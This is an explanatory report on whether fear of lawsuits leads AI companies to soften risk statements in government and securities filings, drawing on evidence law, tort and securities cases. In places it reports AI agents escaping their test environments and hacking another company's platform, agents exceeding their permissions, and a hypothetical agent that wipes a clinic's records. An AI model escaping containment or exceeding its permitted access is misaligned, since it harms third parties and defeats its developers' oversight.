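# Does fear of legal liability explain why AI companies say less about risk in formal filings?

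## The explanation to be tested and what it predicts

A handful of companies build the most capable AI systems: OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT; Anthropic, which makes Claude; Google, with its laboratory Google DeepMind; Meta; and Elon Musk's xAI, now part of SpaceX. Their leaders talk about the technology's dangers in interviews and essays, and the companies also write about them to governments and investors, but these accounts do not always match. The liability explanation is that they differ because a written statement of risk exposes a company to lawsuits or enforcement.

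The public statements can be very strong. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published in September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), worried that within 6 to 12 months a swarm of AI agents (programs that carry out tasks on their own) could take over the entire internet, potentially causing hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The same month OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote of "two ways AI progress could go very badly", the first being that humans lose control of AI (Scribner, 2026, *Sam Altman reveals the 2 AI threats that scare him most*). *Sam Altman addresses AI doomsday fears in new interview* (Shontell, 2026) reported that Amodei has put the probability of doom at 10% to 25% and Elon Musk has put it at 10% to 20%. The same companies' written submissions to governments are often milder.

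"Softening" means that a company's formal filings describe risks more weakly or narrowly than its leaders do in public, or omit them. A formal filing is a document that a company submits to a public body in its own name.

Companies differ a good deal in how much they soften their statements about risk. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, compared leaders' statements with corporate communications in late 2025. Google DeepMind's leaders regularly discussed extreme risks in media interviews, but its corporate communications rarely mentioned them. xAI's corporate communications didn't address the subject, though Musk has warned about it since 2014. Anthropic raised extreme risks in both places and Meta in neither, so at Meta there was little gap to explain. The comparison covers all kinds of company communications, so it is only a rough guide to what companies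 tell governments. Some of what looks like softening at Google may also just be disagreement between two executives. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, has compared AI to nuclear energy, while Sundar Pichai, who runs Google, told a 2025 summit in Paris that the biggest risk could be missing out.

### Six kinds of document

"Formal filing" covers documents subject to different legal rules, and the liability explanation depends on those rules. The table compares these documents with informal statements under US law, where AI companies face most of their legal exposure.

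| Document | Who must write it | Who reads it | What law governs it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interview | Nobody; an executive agrees to talk | The public | General law on fraud and deceptive advertising |
| Blog post or essay | Nobody; an executive or company chooses to publish | The public, researchers, journalists | The same general law |
| Consultation submission | Nobody; a company answers a government's public request for views on policy | Officials, and anyone who looks it up | A ban on knowingly false statements to government, but no general duty to be complete |
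| Sworn testimony | A witness whom a court or legislature calls | Judges, juries, legislators | The law of perjury |
| Mandatory safety report | Large AI developers, under statutes such as California's 2025 frontier AI act | Regulators, and often the public | The statute that demands the report, with penalties for false statements |
| Securities filing | A company selling shares to the public (the S-1) or already listed (the annual 10-K) | Investors and the Securities and Exchange Commission | Securities law, which punishes misleading omissions as well as falsehoods |

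A company normally breaks no rule by leaving the risk of catastrophe out of a consultation submission, but leaving it out of an S-1 may break a serious one if a reasonable investor would have wanted to know about it.

The difference between speech and writing matters less than people tend to assume. Amodei's essay is a written document, as a formal submission is, and anyone can download it. OpenAI published two blog posts on 6 September 2026, one signed by an individual and the other in the company's name. In the first, *An Alien Mind*, Pachocki (2026) wrote as the company's chief scientist and called for stronger safeguards and international coordination. The second dealt with recursive self-improvement, the use of AI to build the next generation of AI. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI lays out its progress towards 'recursive self-improvement'*, highlighted its admission that the company does "not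 yet know how to safely get all the way" there. So a company will sometimes publish a frank written statement about its own work, under its own name, when nobody has required it to. This weakens any version of the liability explanation in which lawyers fear a statement simply because it is in writing.

The evidence from testimony is also mixed. The Miami Herald's *Elon Musk's 4 court words just changed the AI debate* reports that Musk told the court in his suit against OpenAI that AI "could kill us all". But he was the plaintiff, and the warning suited his side. Altman's message to Congress changed a lot between 2023 and 2025, though the setting was much the same. According to the Future of Life Institute, he urged senators in 2023 to adopt federal licensing and outside audits, then told lawmakers in 2025 that requiring government approval would be "disastrous" for American leadership in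 AI.

Companies also discuss risk in the briefs their lawyers write during a case. In the Musk litigation, OpenAI's lawyers moved to exclude the testimony of Stuart Russell, a computer scientist who warns about extinction. The Decoder's *OpenAI calls Stuart Russell a doomer in court* notes that they called him a "prominent AI doomer" and his views "speculative" and "alarmist", although Altman had co-signed a declaration with him in 2023. The lawsuit plainly shaped how OpenAI talked about risk, but the lawyers' aim was to exclude a hostile witness rather than to keep an admission off the record.

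### How a lawsuit could make a company say less

A plaintiff begins a civil lawsuit by filing a complaint, which sets out what the defendant allegedly did, which law that broke and what the court should do about it. In November 2026, for example, four advocacy groups filed Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) in a San Francisco court against Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX. It opens with a July 2026 incident in which hundreds of AI agents escaped their test environments at OpenAI and hacked another company's platform. The groups want an injunction, a court order to do something or stop doing it. According to the summary in CBS News' *Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI developers can't control their own tech*, they accuse the companies of "knowingly" building technology that poses catastrophic risks. An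 executive's past warnings are an obvious place to look for evidence that a company knew of the risks.

The defendant can ask the judge to throw the case out. If the judge refuses, the case moves on to discovery, which is very broad in US courts. Each side can demand the other's relevant documents, including emails and chat messages, and question its witnesses under oath. Most cases settle or fail before a jury hears them, so a damaging written statement often matters because it affects settlement negotiations.

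Legal privilege is the main exception to discovery. It protects confidential communications between a client and a lawyer made for the purpose of legal advice, and it usually covers a draft sent to the lawyers for that purpose. It does not protect the underlying facts, or a document that the company has already sent to a government, since that document is no longer confidential.

This has two consequences for testing the liability explanation. First, softening a filing gives a company limited protection. If engineers have discussed a danger in ordinary emails, a plaintiff can get those emails, and the mild filing may then look like concealment. Second, a lawyer could cut a paragraph about catastrophe from a draft without anyone outside the company learning of it, so direct evidence of legal editing will be scarce whether or not the editing happens. Any test therefore has to rely on indirect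 evidence, mostly the pattern of what companies say in which documents.

### Two mechanisms

The liability explanation is really two explanations.

The first concerns admissions. A person injured by a product often has to prove that the company knew or should have known of the danger. The company's own statements are good evidence of this, and the hearsay rule, which keeps many out-of-court statements from juries, does not exclude them. Knowledge also matters for punitive damages, which a court can add to compensation when a defendant consciously disregarded a known danger. VandeHei and Allen (2026) write in *Behind the Curtain*, "Candor is good for safety but terrible for litigation." They expect general counsels, the companies' chief lawyers, to push hard for less candor. They are journalists predicting what lawyers would rationally do, and they name no lawyer who has done it.

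They also give the reply that defence lawyers will make, which is that the companies often spoke about the dangers and worked to reduce them. This reply has some merit, because one common claim against a manufacturer is failure to warn, and a company that warned has an answer to it. But the answer works best when the warning reached the person who was hurt. Few chatbot users read consultation submissions, so a frank submission could give a plaintiff an admission while doing little for the defence.

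How useful an admission is to a plaintiff depends on the harm it describes. A company's statement that its model gave dangerous medical advice in tests would be very useful to a patient who sued after following such advice. A sentence about human extinction is much less useful, because nobody has suffered that harm yet and nobody would be alive to sue if it happened. Lawyers have begun to ask whether executives' extinction warnings would let somebody sue in advance, though the title of a Law360 article, *Sue To Stop AI Armageddon? Not So Fast, Attys Say*, suggests that some are doubtful. Agents that break into other people's computers fall between these two cases. Kovacs (2026) reports in *Anthropic Flags AI Agent Liability Risks as OpenAI Faces Hacking Lawsuit* that OpenAI already faces a suit over its agents' attacks, and that Anthropic has warned that liability for autonomous AI is an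 open legal question. When the law is that unsettled, a cautious lawyer may cut a sentence that would have done the company no harm.

The second mechanism is that investors can compare a company's filings with what it says elsewhere. Suppose a company's S-1 calls loss of control a remote possibility, but in the same year the company tells a government agency that it expects trouble controlling its next model. If the share price then falls, an investor who lost money can use the statement to the agency to argue that the S-1 misled buyers about something material, meaning important enough that a reasonable investor would weigh it.

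Under the second mechanism, the trouble comes from a mismatch between the submission and the S-1, which the company can remove by softening the submission or sharpening the S-1. Law360's *Anthropic's 'Existential Risks' Warning Sets Stage For AI IPOs* reports that Anthropic's S-1 has more than 90 pages of risk disclosures and mentions "existential risks to humanity". Once a company has told investors that much, it has little to gain under this mechanism from saying less about risk in a consultation submission.

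So the two mechanisms pull in different directions on securities filings. Fear of admissions is a reason to write as little as possible about danger anywhere. Fear of investors is a reason to write a great deal in the S-1 and then to contradict it nowhere. The second should also start to bite at different times for different companies. Google and Meta have filed annual reports for years, while Altman told Shontell that OpenAI will not sell shares to the public until 2027. (Fraud law covers private share sales too, so an unlisted company is not entirely free of the problem.)

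### The predictions

If legal exposure causes softening, five things should follow.

| Prediction | Why it follows | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Softening follows the legal form of a document and not its audience | Legal duties and penalties attach to the type of document | Documents under the same legal rules differ according to who will read them |
| Softening grows with legal exposure | More users, more lawsuits and a share sale all raise the price of a bad sentence | Filings were just as mild before the company had much to lose, or get franker as suits arrive |
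| Softening is strongest for statements about the company's own products | An injured person needs evidence about the product that did the harm | Filings admit faults in the company's own models and go quiet about AI in general |
| Softening reaches interviews, if these carry the same legal weight | A plaintiff can quote a recording as easily as a letter | Executives keep speaking freely although a court could use their words |
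| Softening eases where the law protects candour | Protection lowers the cost of a frank sentence | Protected and unprotected documents are equally mild |

The first prediction can be tested fairly cleanly by comparing what a company tells two governments in the same year. A plaintiff in San Francisco can quote a submission to the British government about as easily as one to the US government. If the company is much more frank about risk with one than the other, fear of an American injury suit is a poor explanation of the difference.

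The fourth is harder to interpret. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, wrote that many executives and senior researchers "couch their phrasing in the press to sound sensible" and express more fear privately, as quoted in Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026). If he is right, executives soften their language in interviews too, and the gap between interviews and filings understates the gap between filings and what executives believe. But wanting to sound sensible is a worry about reputation rather than liability. In *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026), Amodei gave a similar reason for measured language, saying that sensational talk of doom in 2023 and 2024 had made a backlash inevitable. Some interviews also show no sign of legal caution. The headline of CBS News' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei*, a television interview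 of 13 September 2026, quotes him as saying that "for too long the industry lied" about AI risks.

Four other explanations compete with the legal one, and each predicts a different pattern.

- **A political audience hostile to regulation:** softening should change when the government changes, even if the law stays the same.
- **Authorship by policy staff:** filings should sound like the policy team whatever their legal form, and unlike anything an executive writes personally.
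- **The narrow question the government asked:** catastrophe should appear in submissions when officials ask about it and be missing when they ask about something else.
- **A real change of view:** executives' interviews and essays should become milder at about the same time as the filings.

The last of these makes dates important. In 2023 Altman spoke of "lights out for all of us", but by 2025 he was writing that living through the arrival of superhuman AI would feel "impressive but manageable", a shift the Future of Life Institute recorded. By September 2026 he was again warning about loss of control. A mild submission from 2025 therefore looks much less like softening when compared with his statements from that year than with those from 2023 or 2026.

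## How a risk statement can be used against a company in an injury suit

Suppose the chief executive of an AI company tells a television interviewer, "Our agents sometimes get around the limits we set, and we can't yet reliably stop them." A year later, one of those agents breaks into a clinic's computers and wipes the medication records. A patient gets the wrong dose, falls ill and sues the company. To play the interview for the jury, the patient's lawyers have to show that the hearsay rule doesn't exclude it and that it is relevant to the case, and they have to answer the objection that it would unfairly prejudice the jurors. If the judge admits the interview, the jurors decide how much weight to give it.

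### Past the hearsay rule

Hearsay is a statement made outside the courtroom that someone offers as proof that it is true. Judges usually keep it out because the other side can't cross-examine the speaker. That objection makes little sense when the statement is the company's own, because the company can come to court and explain it.

Rule 801(d)(2) of the *Federal Rules of Evidence* covers a party's own statements, statements it adopted, and statements by a person it authorised to speak on the subject. It also covers statements employees make about matters within their jobs while they hold those jobs. The rule applies equally to recordings and signed documents. A chief executive who talks to a journalist about the company's products is an employee discussing a matter within the job, and usually an authorised speaker too.

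The statement doesn't have to be a confession. The committee that drafts the rules dropped the word "admissions" from the rule's title in 2011 because a statement can qualify "even if it 'admitted' nothing", as quoted in vLex's *§ 32.05 Statements ("Admissions") of Party-Opponents*, a chapter of an evidence treatise. According to the same chapter, the speaker needs no first-hand knowledge and may be giving an opinion. So the hearsay rule doesn't exclude an executive's guess that AI has a 10% chance of ending in catastrophe, though a witness on the stand would probably have to qualify as an expert before offering the same guess.

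California's state courts use the state's Evidence Code instead. Section 1220 admits a party's own statement, section 1221 admits a statement the party has adopted, and *Evidence Code section 1222* admits a statement by someone the party authorised to speak for it on the subject. Judges usually analyse company statements under section 1222, as *Struggling with Evidence* (Simons, Watt and colleagues, 2023) explains.

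Authority to speak for a company can be implied, and it hardly needs proving for someone at the top. *O'Mary v. Mitsubishi Electronics America, Inc.* (1997) was an age-discrimination case in which a vice-president had told his managers that senior leaders wanted to replace managers over 40, and that the president agreed. Sills, who wrote the appeal court's opinion, saw no question that the president's words counted as the company's. The vice-president's rank alone did not settle the matter, but his words counted too because passing on company policy was part of his job.

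A chief executive's statement in an interview therefore has the same status as one in a filing under both sets of rules. If fear of admissions explained why companies soften risk statements in filings, it ought to make executives soften what they say in interviews too.

The two systems treat a researcher's remark differently. In federal court, it can be used against the company only if it concerns the researcher's own work. vLex's *§ 32.09 Agent Admissions* gives the example of a truck driver, whose statements about his own accident can be used against his employer but whose statements about a securities investigation cannot. A safety researcher's post that her team can't contain the company's agents probably qualifies, but the same post by a colleague in the billing department probably doesn't. Statements made after someone resigns don't qualify, whatever the subject, although the patient's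 lawyers can call that person as a witness.

California has no such rule for ordinary employees. It nearly adopted one in the 1960s, according to the California Law Revision Commission's *Comparison of Evidence Code with Federal Rules* (2003), but the drafters dropped it after a State Bar committee objected that employees' damaging statements often rest on faulty knowledge. This affected which emails could be used against Ford when two truck owners sued over a failing engine. Simons and colleagues report that the appeal court accepted email chains among high-ranking staff but held that the trial judge should have excluded three emails by other employees, including one in which an employee wrote that an engine launch was "not going well". Ford still lost, because admitting those three emails had not changed the result.

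Plaintiffs can also get around the California rule by offering a remark only to show that the company had heard of a danger. The remark is then not hearsay, whether or not it was true. Simons and colleagues summarise a 2022 case against a home for disabled people over its handyman's alleged sexual assault on a resident. The home's owner had told police that the man had a history of harassing female employees. The appeal court treated the owner's words as an admission. It accepted what other employees had told police as evidence that the home was on notice, and the police report as an official record. So a statement in a government file can reach a jury, and even a junior employee's words can help to prove what an employer knew.

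### Relevance, prejudice and weight

Under federal Rule 401, evidence is relevant if it makes any fact that matters to the case more or less likely, and the executive's remark about agents easily meets that standard. Rule 403 is a harder test, because it lets a judge exclude relevant evidence if the danger of unfair prejudice, or of misleading the jury, substantially outweighs its value as proof. California's section 352 does much the same.

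The prejudice has to be unfair, though, and evidence is not unfair just because it is damaging. Sills called confusing the two "a classic error", since the most informative evidence is often the most harmful. An extinction warning is more vulnerable to the objection than a remark about agents. "They thought it might kill everybody and they sold it anyway" would be powerful in a closing argument, but it explains very little about why a clinic lost its records. A judge could reasonably worry that jurors would punish the company for frightening them.

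A recent trial shows that an executive's public statements can be used against a company in an injury suit. In 2019 a distracted driver took a Tesla equipped with Autopilot through a Florida intersection, killing Naibel Benavides Leon and severely injuring her boyfriend. Her family sued in state court, and Tesla moved the case to the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida, so the federal rules of evidence applied. The plaintiffs offered statements by Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, about what Autopilot could do. The judge scolded them for using his words out of context in a "misleading" and "manipulative" way, according to Hanson Bridgett's *Tesla's "Nuclear" Verdict* (2025), a law firm's analysis. Jurors still heard the statements, and Tesla cited their "improper admission" as one of its grounds for seeking a new trial. The judge rejected Tesla's arguments, Electrek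 (2026) reports, and upheld the $243 million verdict in February 2026. Tesla was expected to appeal, according to Insurance Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026).

An executive's public remarks can therefore matter in an injury suit, but Musk's remarks were boasts. Marquette University Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects* lists among them a claim about "superhuman sensors" and a claim that Autopilot is safer than a human driver. The plaintiffs argued that such exaggeration made drivers inattentive. The case is awkward for the liability explanation, because a general counsel who drew a lesson from it would start by cutting reassurance, and a filing that plays down a risk is a kind of reassurance.

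Once a statement is in evidence, jurors decide how much weight to give it, and they may weigh a filing differently from an interview. An executive can say that he was speaking loosely on television, but that excuse is much weaker for a document that several people drafted and the company's lawyers read. On the other hand, a recording lets jurors watch the chief executive make the statement. Experiments, rather than the law of evidence, would have to show which sways jurors more.

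The company can still contradict or explain both statements, because they are evidentiary admissions. An AI company that had told a government agency "we can't reliably stop our agents" could call engineers to testify that they had fixed the problem before the clinic lost its records. A judicial admission, by contrast, is a formal concession inside the lawsuit, such as a sentence in the company's answer to the complaint. It takes the point out of dispute, but binds only the party that makes it. WSHB, a law firm, describes a 2023 California case in which a truck driver's "deemed" admissions (concessions the law attributes to a party, typically for failing to answer formal requests) did not bind his employer.

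### What knowledge proves

Knowledge of a danger does a different job in each kind of claim. The table gives the general US pattern; details vary by state.

| Claim | What the patient has to prove | What the interview contributes |
|---|---|---|
| Negligence | The company failed to take reasonable care against a risk it could foresee | Evidence that it did foresee the risk, though not that a workable precaution existed |
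| Failure to warn | The company gave no adequate warning of a danger it knew or should have known about | Evidence that it knew, and also some evidence that it spoke openly |
| Design defect | The product was unreasonably dangerous, often because a safer design was feasible | Usually little, since many states don't require proof that the company knew |
| Punitive damages | The company consciously disregarded a known danger, or did something comparably bad | A good deal, if it shows that leaders knew of this danger and went ahead |

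The last row can account for most of what a company owes. The Florida jury set compensation at $129 million and put a third of the blame on Tesla, making its share about $43 million. The jury then added $200 million in punitive damages. Hanson Bridgett reports that the judge told jurors they needed clear and convincing evidence of intentional misconduct or gross negligence to award punitive damages, and that they should consider Tesla's knowledge of the danger when setting the amount. More than four-fifths of what Tesla owed therefore depended on a finding about its state of mind. Tesla had refused the plaintiffs' offer to settle for $60 million, according to Fortune (2025).

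The plaintiff has to prove that the company knew about the specific danger that caused the harm. In *Bowser v. Ford Motor Co.* (California Court of Appeal, 2022), internal documents showed that Ford knew fuel injectors, turbochargers and exhaust valves in one engine were failing at excessive rates. The Bowsers owned a truck with that engine, and its injectors had failed. The jury awarded them about $254,000 in punitive damages, six times their compensation under the state's warranty law.

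A general warning such as "AI could be catastrophic" is weaker evidence against an AI company than a test report showing that a named model deletes files outside the folder it has permission to use. The warning identifies no product or flaw, and it applies to a competitor's model as well as to the defendant's. It also does little to help prove causation, because the fact that a company foresaw an AI takeover does not mean it foresaw a dosing error at a clinic.

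Judges already apply similar reasoning to past accidents. The judge in the Tesla case considered whether earlier Autopilot crashes were substantially similar to the one on trial (U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida, *Order on Admissibility of Other Accidents*, 2025). The invented interview partly matches the patient's case. It concerns the company's own agents and the type of failure that hurt the patient, but it doesn't say which model failed, how often or under what conditions.

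### Putting numbers on negligence

In a 1947 case about a runaway barge, Judge Learned Hand put negligence into algebra. Let B be the burden, or cost, of a precaution, P the probability of an accident without it, and L the loss if the accident happens. A defendant who skips the precaution is negligent if

B < P × L.

Suppose the executive in the interview also put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 10%, and the plaintiff estimates the loss at $300 billion. Then P × L is $30 billion, and the company was negligent if it failed to take a precaution that would have prevented the catastrophe for less than that. Most real precautions only reduce a risk, but one that cut the probability from 10% to 9% would still be worth $3 billion, enough to pay for a great deal of safety research.

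The formula breaks down if the loss is extinction. At $10 million a life, close to the figure US agencies use, eight billion deaths come to $80 quadrillion. A tenth of that is $8 quadrillion, more than 60 times what the whole world produces in a year. Every conceivable precaution then passes the test, including closing the company.

A court would resist nearly every step of this argument. The patient needs a probability for this company's product, but the 10% is an offhand estimate about a whole industry over an unstated period. The patient also has to name a precaution and show that it would have prevented this accident. The burden of holding a product back includes the benefits customers lose, which may be enormous. Most juries never see the formula, since judges usually ask them only what a reasonably careful company would have done. Many judges would also think legislators should decide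 whether anyone should build advanced AI.

Nobody would be left to sue over extinction, so a company's legal exposure comes from smaller harms, where the same arithmetic works much better. Suppose a company's own tests show that an agent exceeds its permissions once in every 10,000 tasks, customers run a million tasks a year, and each failure costs somebody $50,000 on average. The expected loss is $5 million a year. A monitoring system that cost $1 million and halved the failures would save $2.5 million, so the company ought to have installed it. A plaintiff's lawyer would find that test result much more useful than the 10% figure.

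### Statements made to government

When a company writes to federal officials, the false-statements law (section 1001 of title 18 of the US Code) also makes it a crime to knowingly and wilfully say something materially false, or to conceal a material fact by a trick or scheme. Concealment is generally a crime only if the company has a legal duty to disclose the fact, and a company that answers a consultation voluntarily usually has no such duty. An honest forecast that turns out to be wrong is not a crime either.

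A company that warns officials candidly is safe under section 1001, but it takes a risk if it writes "we are confident we can control our agents" when its leaders believe the opposite. The statute therefore gives lawyers a reason to delete reassurances, but not true warnings.

The second rule is petitioning immunity. In *Mine Workers v. Pennington* (1965), a small coal company complained that a union and the large operators had lobbied officials to drive small operators out of business. The U.S. Supreme Court held that joint efforts to influence officials do not break antitrust law, even if the aim is to eliminate competition. In 1972 the Court applied the same principle to efforts to influence administrative agencies, and lower courts have since extended the protection well beyond antitrust. A company that asks an agency not to regulate AI agents is therefore generally safe from a suit over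 the request itself.

The immunity does not keep the submission from a jury, however. Footnote 3 of the *Pennington* opinion lets trial judges admit evidence of lobbying if they find it "probative and not unduly prejudicial". The footnote concerns antitrust, where such evidence can show the purpose of other conduct, but a patient's lawyers could similarly argue that the submission shows what the company knew. The company would reply that using its petition this way discourages petitioning, and some judges might agree.

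A plaintiff's lawyers may not need the submission. According to *The Admissibility of Evidence Protected by Noerr-Pennington* (Lewyn, 1989), courts are most likely to admit evidence of protected lobbying when it is superfluous. That fits the AI companies rather well. Once a chief executive has said on television that the company can't reliably control its agents, the same sentence in a consultation submission adds little to a plaintiff's case, so the company gains little by leaving it out.

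### When candour helps the defendant

A defence lawyer could also argue that disclosing a risk lowers a company's legal exposure. Disclosure helps answer a claim of failure to warn, and it is evidence of good faith. If a company told the authorities about a danger and worked on it, a plaintiff would find it harder to portray the company as callous and so win punitive damages.

Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues (2025), in *Catastrophic Liability*, argue that transparency lowers liability, drawing on nuclear power, aviation, healthcare and cybersecurity. They cite research in which judges, attorneys and insurers confirmed that good documentation of how a nuclear operator governs its risks can significantly reduce its liability and improve its access to insurance. Aviation software developers must keep records throughout a program's life, which Kierans and colleagues say has reduced uncertainty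 about liability. They recommend that AI developers likewise document the capabilities they discover and the safety measures they take.

A 1957 statute weakens the nuclear comparison by capping American operators' liability for accidents. AI companies have no such cap, so candour about risk can cost them a good deal more in damages.

Kierans and colleagues also give the best argument against their own conclusion. In *The T. J. Hooper*, a 1932 case they describe, a court found a tugboat's owner negligent because the boat had no working radio receiver. Most tugs had none, but the court weighed the price of a radio against the value of the lost cargo. AI companies can't rely on industry custom either, so a court would ask what reasonable care requires. Kierans and colleagues argue that a company that publicly acknowledges catastrophic risks and commits to safety standards strengthens the case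 that reasonable care requires those standards. Some voluntary US government guidance suggests having a plan to halt development or deployment of a system that poses unacceptable risk. Kierans and colleagues wrote that many leading developers appeared to have no such plan, and thought this could expose the companies to negligence claims.

Candour about a danger can protect a company that acts on it, because the record then shows both the danger and the response, but it can hurt a company that does nothing. Kierans and colleagues argue by analogy with other industries, and no AI verdict has tested their argument.

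Warnings also give a company only limited protection. Tesla argued after the trial that it had provided extensive warnings. Autopilot locks out a driver who keeps ignoring its alerts, and this driver had collected 23 of these "strikeouts" in three months, including one on the day of the crash, according to Marquette University Law School. The plaintiffs' expert used this record to argue that a longer lockout would have prevented the accident. According to WSHB, which wrote about the case from the defence side, the court let the punitive claim go to the jury because Tesla's marketing, design choices and warnings together could show conscious disregard of known risks.

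### One sentence in three documents

The executive's statement in the interview, "Our agents sometimes get around the limits we set, and we can't yet reliably stop them," is admissible against the company in federal court and in California. The executive can tell the jury that it was simplified for television and referred to last year's model.

In a consultation submission the sentence is just as admissible. The company's name is on the document, so nobody needs to argue about whether the person who drafted it had authority, even in California. The company will also find the words harder to disown. Section 1001 now applies, but the sentence is true. Petitioning immunity protects whatever the company was asking the government to do, and probably leaves the sentence available as evidence. (What the company told its investors is a separate matter.)

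A safety report would probably word the risk more specifically, since a useful report identifies the model and the tests and gives the failure rate. The sentence might become "In 200 trials, the model exceeded its permissions three times." The patient could then point to a specific defect in a specific product, documented before the accident, and an expert could put the 1.5% rate into Hand's formula. The report could also help the defence, because it will normally describe the safeguards the company added. If a statute requires the report, leaving the result out may break the law.

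In an injury suit, then, the sentence is most dangerous to the company if it appears in the safety report. It is much less dangerous in the submission, and slightly less dangerous still in the interview.

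## What securities and consumer-protection law does to risk statements

Securities law gives companies reasons to write about danger that injury law doesn't. Investors who lose money usually complain that a warning was missing or too mild, while injured people use a company's warnings as evidence against it. Consumer-protection law mostly has the same effect as securities law.

### What investors can sue over

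Rule 10b-5 is the main US rule against securities fraud. The text in eCFR's *Employment of manipulative and deceptive devices* forbids anyone "to make any untrue statement of a material fact" in connection with buying or selling a security. It also forbids omitting a material fact if that makes the rest of the statement misleading. The rule doesn't specify a medium, so a statement in an interview or a consultation submission can violate it if it misleads people who trade the company's shares.

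The rule also applies to companies that aren't listed on a stock market. In 2018 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) used it against Theranos, a private blood-testing company, over claims it made to investors and through the press. OpenAI and Anthropic have raised tens of billions of dollars in private share sales, and the rule covered what they told the buyers.

An investor who sues must prove that a statement was false or misleading on a material point and that the speaker knew this or was reckless about it (scienter). The investor must also have relied on the statement and lost money as a result. For widely traded shares, courts presume reliance, on the theory that the market price reflects what a company has said publicly. They don't presume it for a buyer in a private round. Few venture capitalists seem likely to buy shares because of an answer to a government consultation,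 so OpenAI and Anthropic probably had little reason to worry about investor lawsuits over their submissions from 2023 to 2025.

Section 11 of the Securities Act is narrower and much harsher. It covers only registration statements, such as an S-1, once they take legal effect. The U.S. Code's *Civil liabilities on account of false registration statement* lets anyone who acquires the shares sue if the document contained an untrue statement of a material fact or left out a material fact that it needed. Buyers don't have to prove that anyone meant to mislead them or that they read the document, though those who bought after the company had published a full year's earnings must show that they relied on the registration statement.

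Directors and underwriters (the banks that sell the shares) can avoid liability by proving that they investigated reasonably and believed the document. The company cannot use that defence, but it can avoid paying if it proves that the buyer already knew the truth or that something else caused the price to fall. If a company sells $50 billion of shares and the price is 20% lower when the buyers sue, it could owe up to $10 billion even if nobody lied. A related provision, Section 12(a)(2), covers prospectuses and spoken sales pitches, but sellers can avoid liability by proving that they could not reasonably have known of the error.

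Jia's *The LLM Public Offering* explains that an S-1 must have a section on the material factors that make the investment risky, although the SEC's disclosure rules don't specifically address modern AI risks. Courts decide whether a possible event is material by weighing its probability and its size, so a 10% chance of an accident that would bankrupt the company is clearly material. This test resembles Hand's formula for negligence, except that the loss is the investor's.

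Extinction is hard to classify as an investment risk, because an investor can't avoid it by buying a different share. State of AI's *Anthropic Spent Five Years Warning That AI Could Kill Us* (2026) suggested that such a risk factor would be either the most material one ever filed or "a category error". A large cyberattack by a company's AI agents, followed by lawsuits and a ban, is much easier to classify, because investors would clearly want to know about it.

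### Silence and half-truths

Companies can often legally leave information out. The U.S. Supreme Court's *Macquarie Infrastructure Corp. v. Moab Partners, L.P.* (2024) concerned a company whose subsidiary stored heavy fuel oil with a sulfur content of about 3%. An international regulation was going to cap sulfur in shipping fuel at 0.5%. Macquarie didn't discuss the cap in its public offering documents, and its shares fell 41% after it announced that customers had booked less storage. An investor argued that SEC rules required Macquarie to disclose the trend, and that staying silent was therefore fraud.

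The Court unanimously disagreed. Rule 10b-5(b) covers half-truths, which are statements that are accurate as far as they go but leave out something critical, but not pure omissions, even when another rule requires the disclosure. The SEC can still punish a breach of its own disclosure rules, and Section 11 covers omissions of facts that a registration statement must contain.

The rule against half-truths is the best support that securities law offers for the liability explanation. If a company answers a consultation on AI and jobs without mentioning loss of control, an investor has no statement to attack. If the company describes its safeguards at length but leaves out that they failed in testing, the investor can argue that it told a half-truth. A cautious lawyer might therefore prefer a submission that avoids the subject to one that discusses it partially. But a full account would also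 be safe from this claim, so the rule doesn't explain why a company would choose saying nothing over giving a full account.

### Warning of something that has already happened

A risk factor can mislead by describing a past event as a future possibility. The leading case is *In re Alphabet, Inc. Securities Litigation* (2021), decided by the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California. Google had found a glitch in its social network, Google+, that exposed users' data to outsiders. According to Quimbee's summary of the case, Google and its parent, Alphabet, concealed the problem to avoid regulatory and government scrutiny, and Alphabet's filings discussed cybersecurity risks only in general terms. The court took the investors' allegations as true because the case was at an early stage.

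The court let the main claims proceed. Cooley PubCo (2021) reports that it found the investors had plausibly alleged a misleading omission, because Alphabet had described a risk as hypothetical when it had already materialized. Alphabet later settled for $350 million. The alleged motive for keeping quiet was fear of regulators and politicians, and keeping quiet created the legal liability.

The Ninth Circuit applied the same reasoning to Facebook in 2023, in *Amalgamated Bank v. Facebook, Inc*. Facebook's 10-K for 2016 had presented the improper use of its users' data by third parties as purely hypothetical. Investors alleged that Facebook already knew that Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy, had misused such data. The court let the claim about misuse proceed, but rejected claims over warnings about security breaches and about the public losing trust in Facebook's products, because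 those warnings did not relate to Cambridge Analytica's misuse of data and the investors had not alleged that those risks had materialised when Facebook filed the report. The Supreme Court agreed to hear Facebook's appeal but dismissed it in November 2024 without a ruling, so the Ninth Circuit's decision stands.

Once an AI company's agents have acted outside their instructions in a serious way, it is legally risky for the company to keep saying only that "our agents could act outside their instructions." The company needs to report the incident or rewrite the warning.

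Morrison Foerster's *De-Risking Your Risk Disclosures*, however, advised companies after the Alphabet ruling to consider an easier response, a disclaimer that listing a risk doesn't imply it hasn't already happened. It also told them not to report "no material changes" to their risk factors when a listed risk had occurred. The disclaimer lengthens a filing but tells the reader very little, and a court might well find that it doesn't excuse concealing a specific fact.

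### How caution protects a company

A warning can also protect an optimistic statement made near it. Venable's *Forward-Looking Statements* (2024) lists three main defences for forecasts that turn out wrong: SEC rules, a statutory safe harbour, and the "bespeaks caution" doctrine, which judges developed. Under that doctrine, a court reads a forecast together with its accompanying warnings. If the warnings were specific enough, a reasonable investor could not have treated the forecast as a promise.

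A well-known example from 1993 involved bonds for the Trump Taj Mahal casino in Atlantic City. The prospectus stated a belief that the casino would earn enough to pay its debts, but it also warned that the casino had no operating history, was unusually large and faced heavy competition. A federal appeals court upheld the dismissal of the bondholders' suit. The doctrine covers only predictions, so it wouldn't have protected the casino if it had misreported its existing debt.

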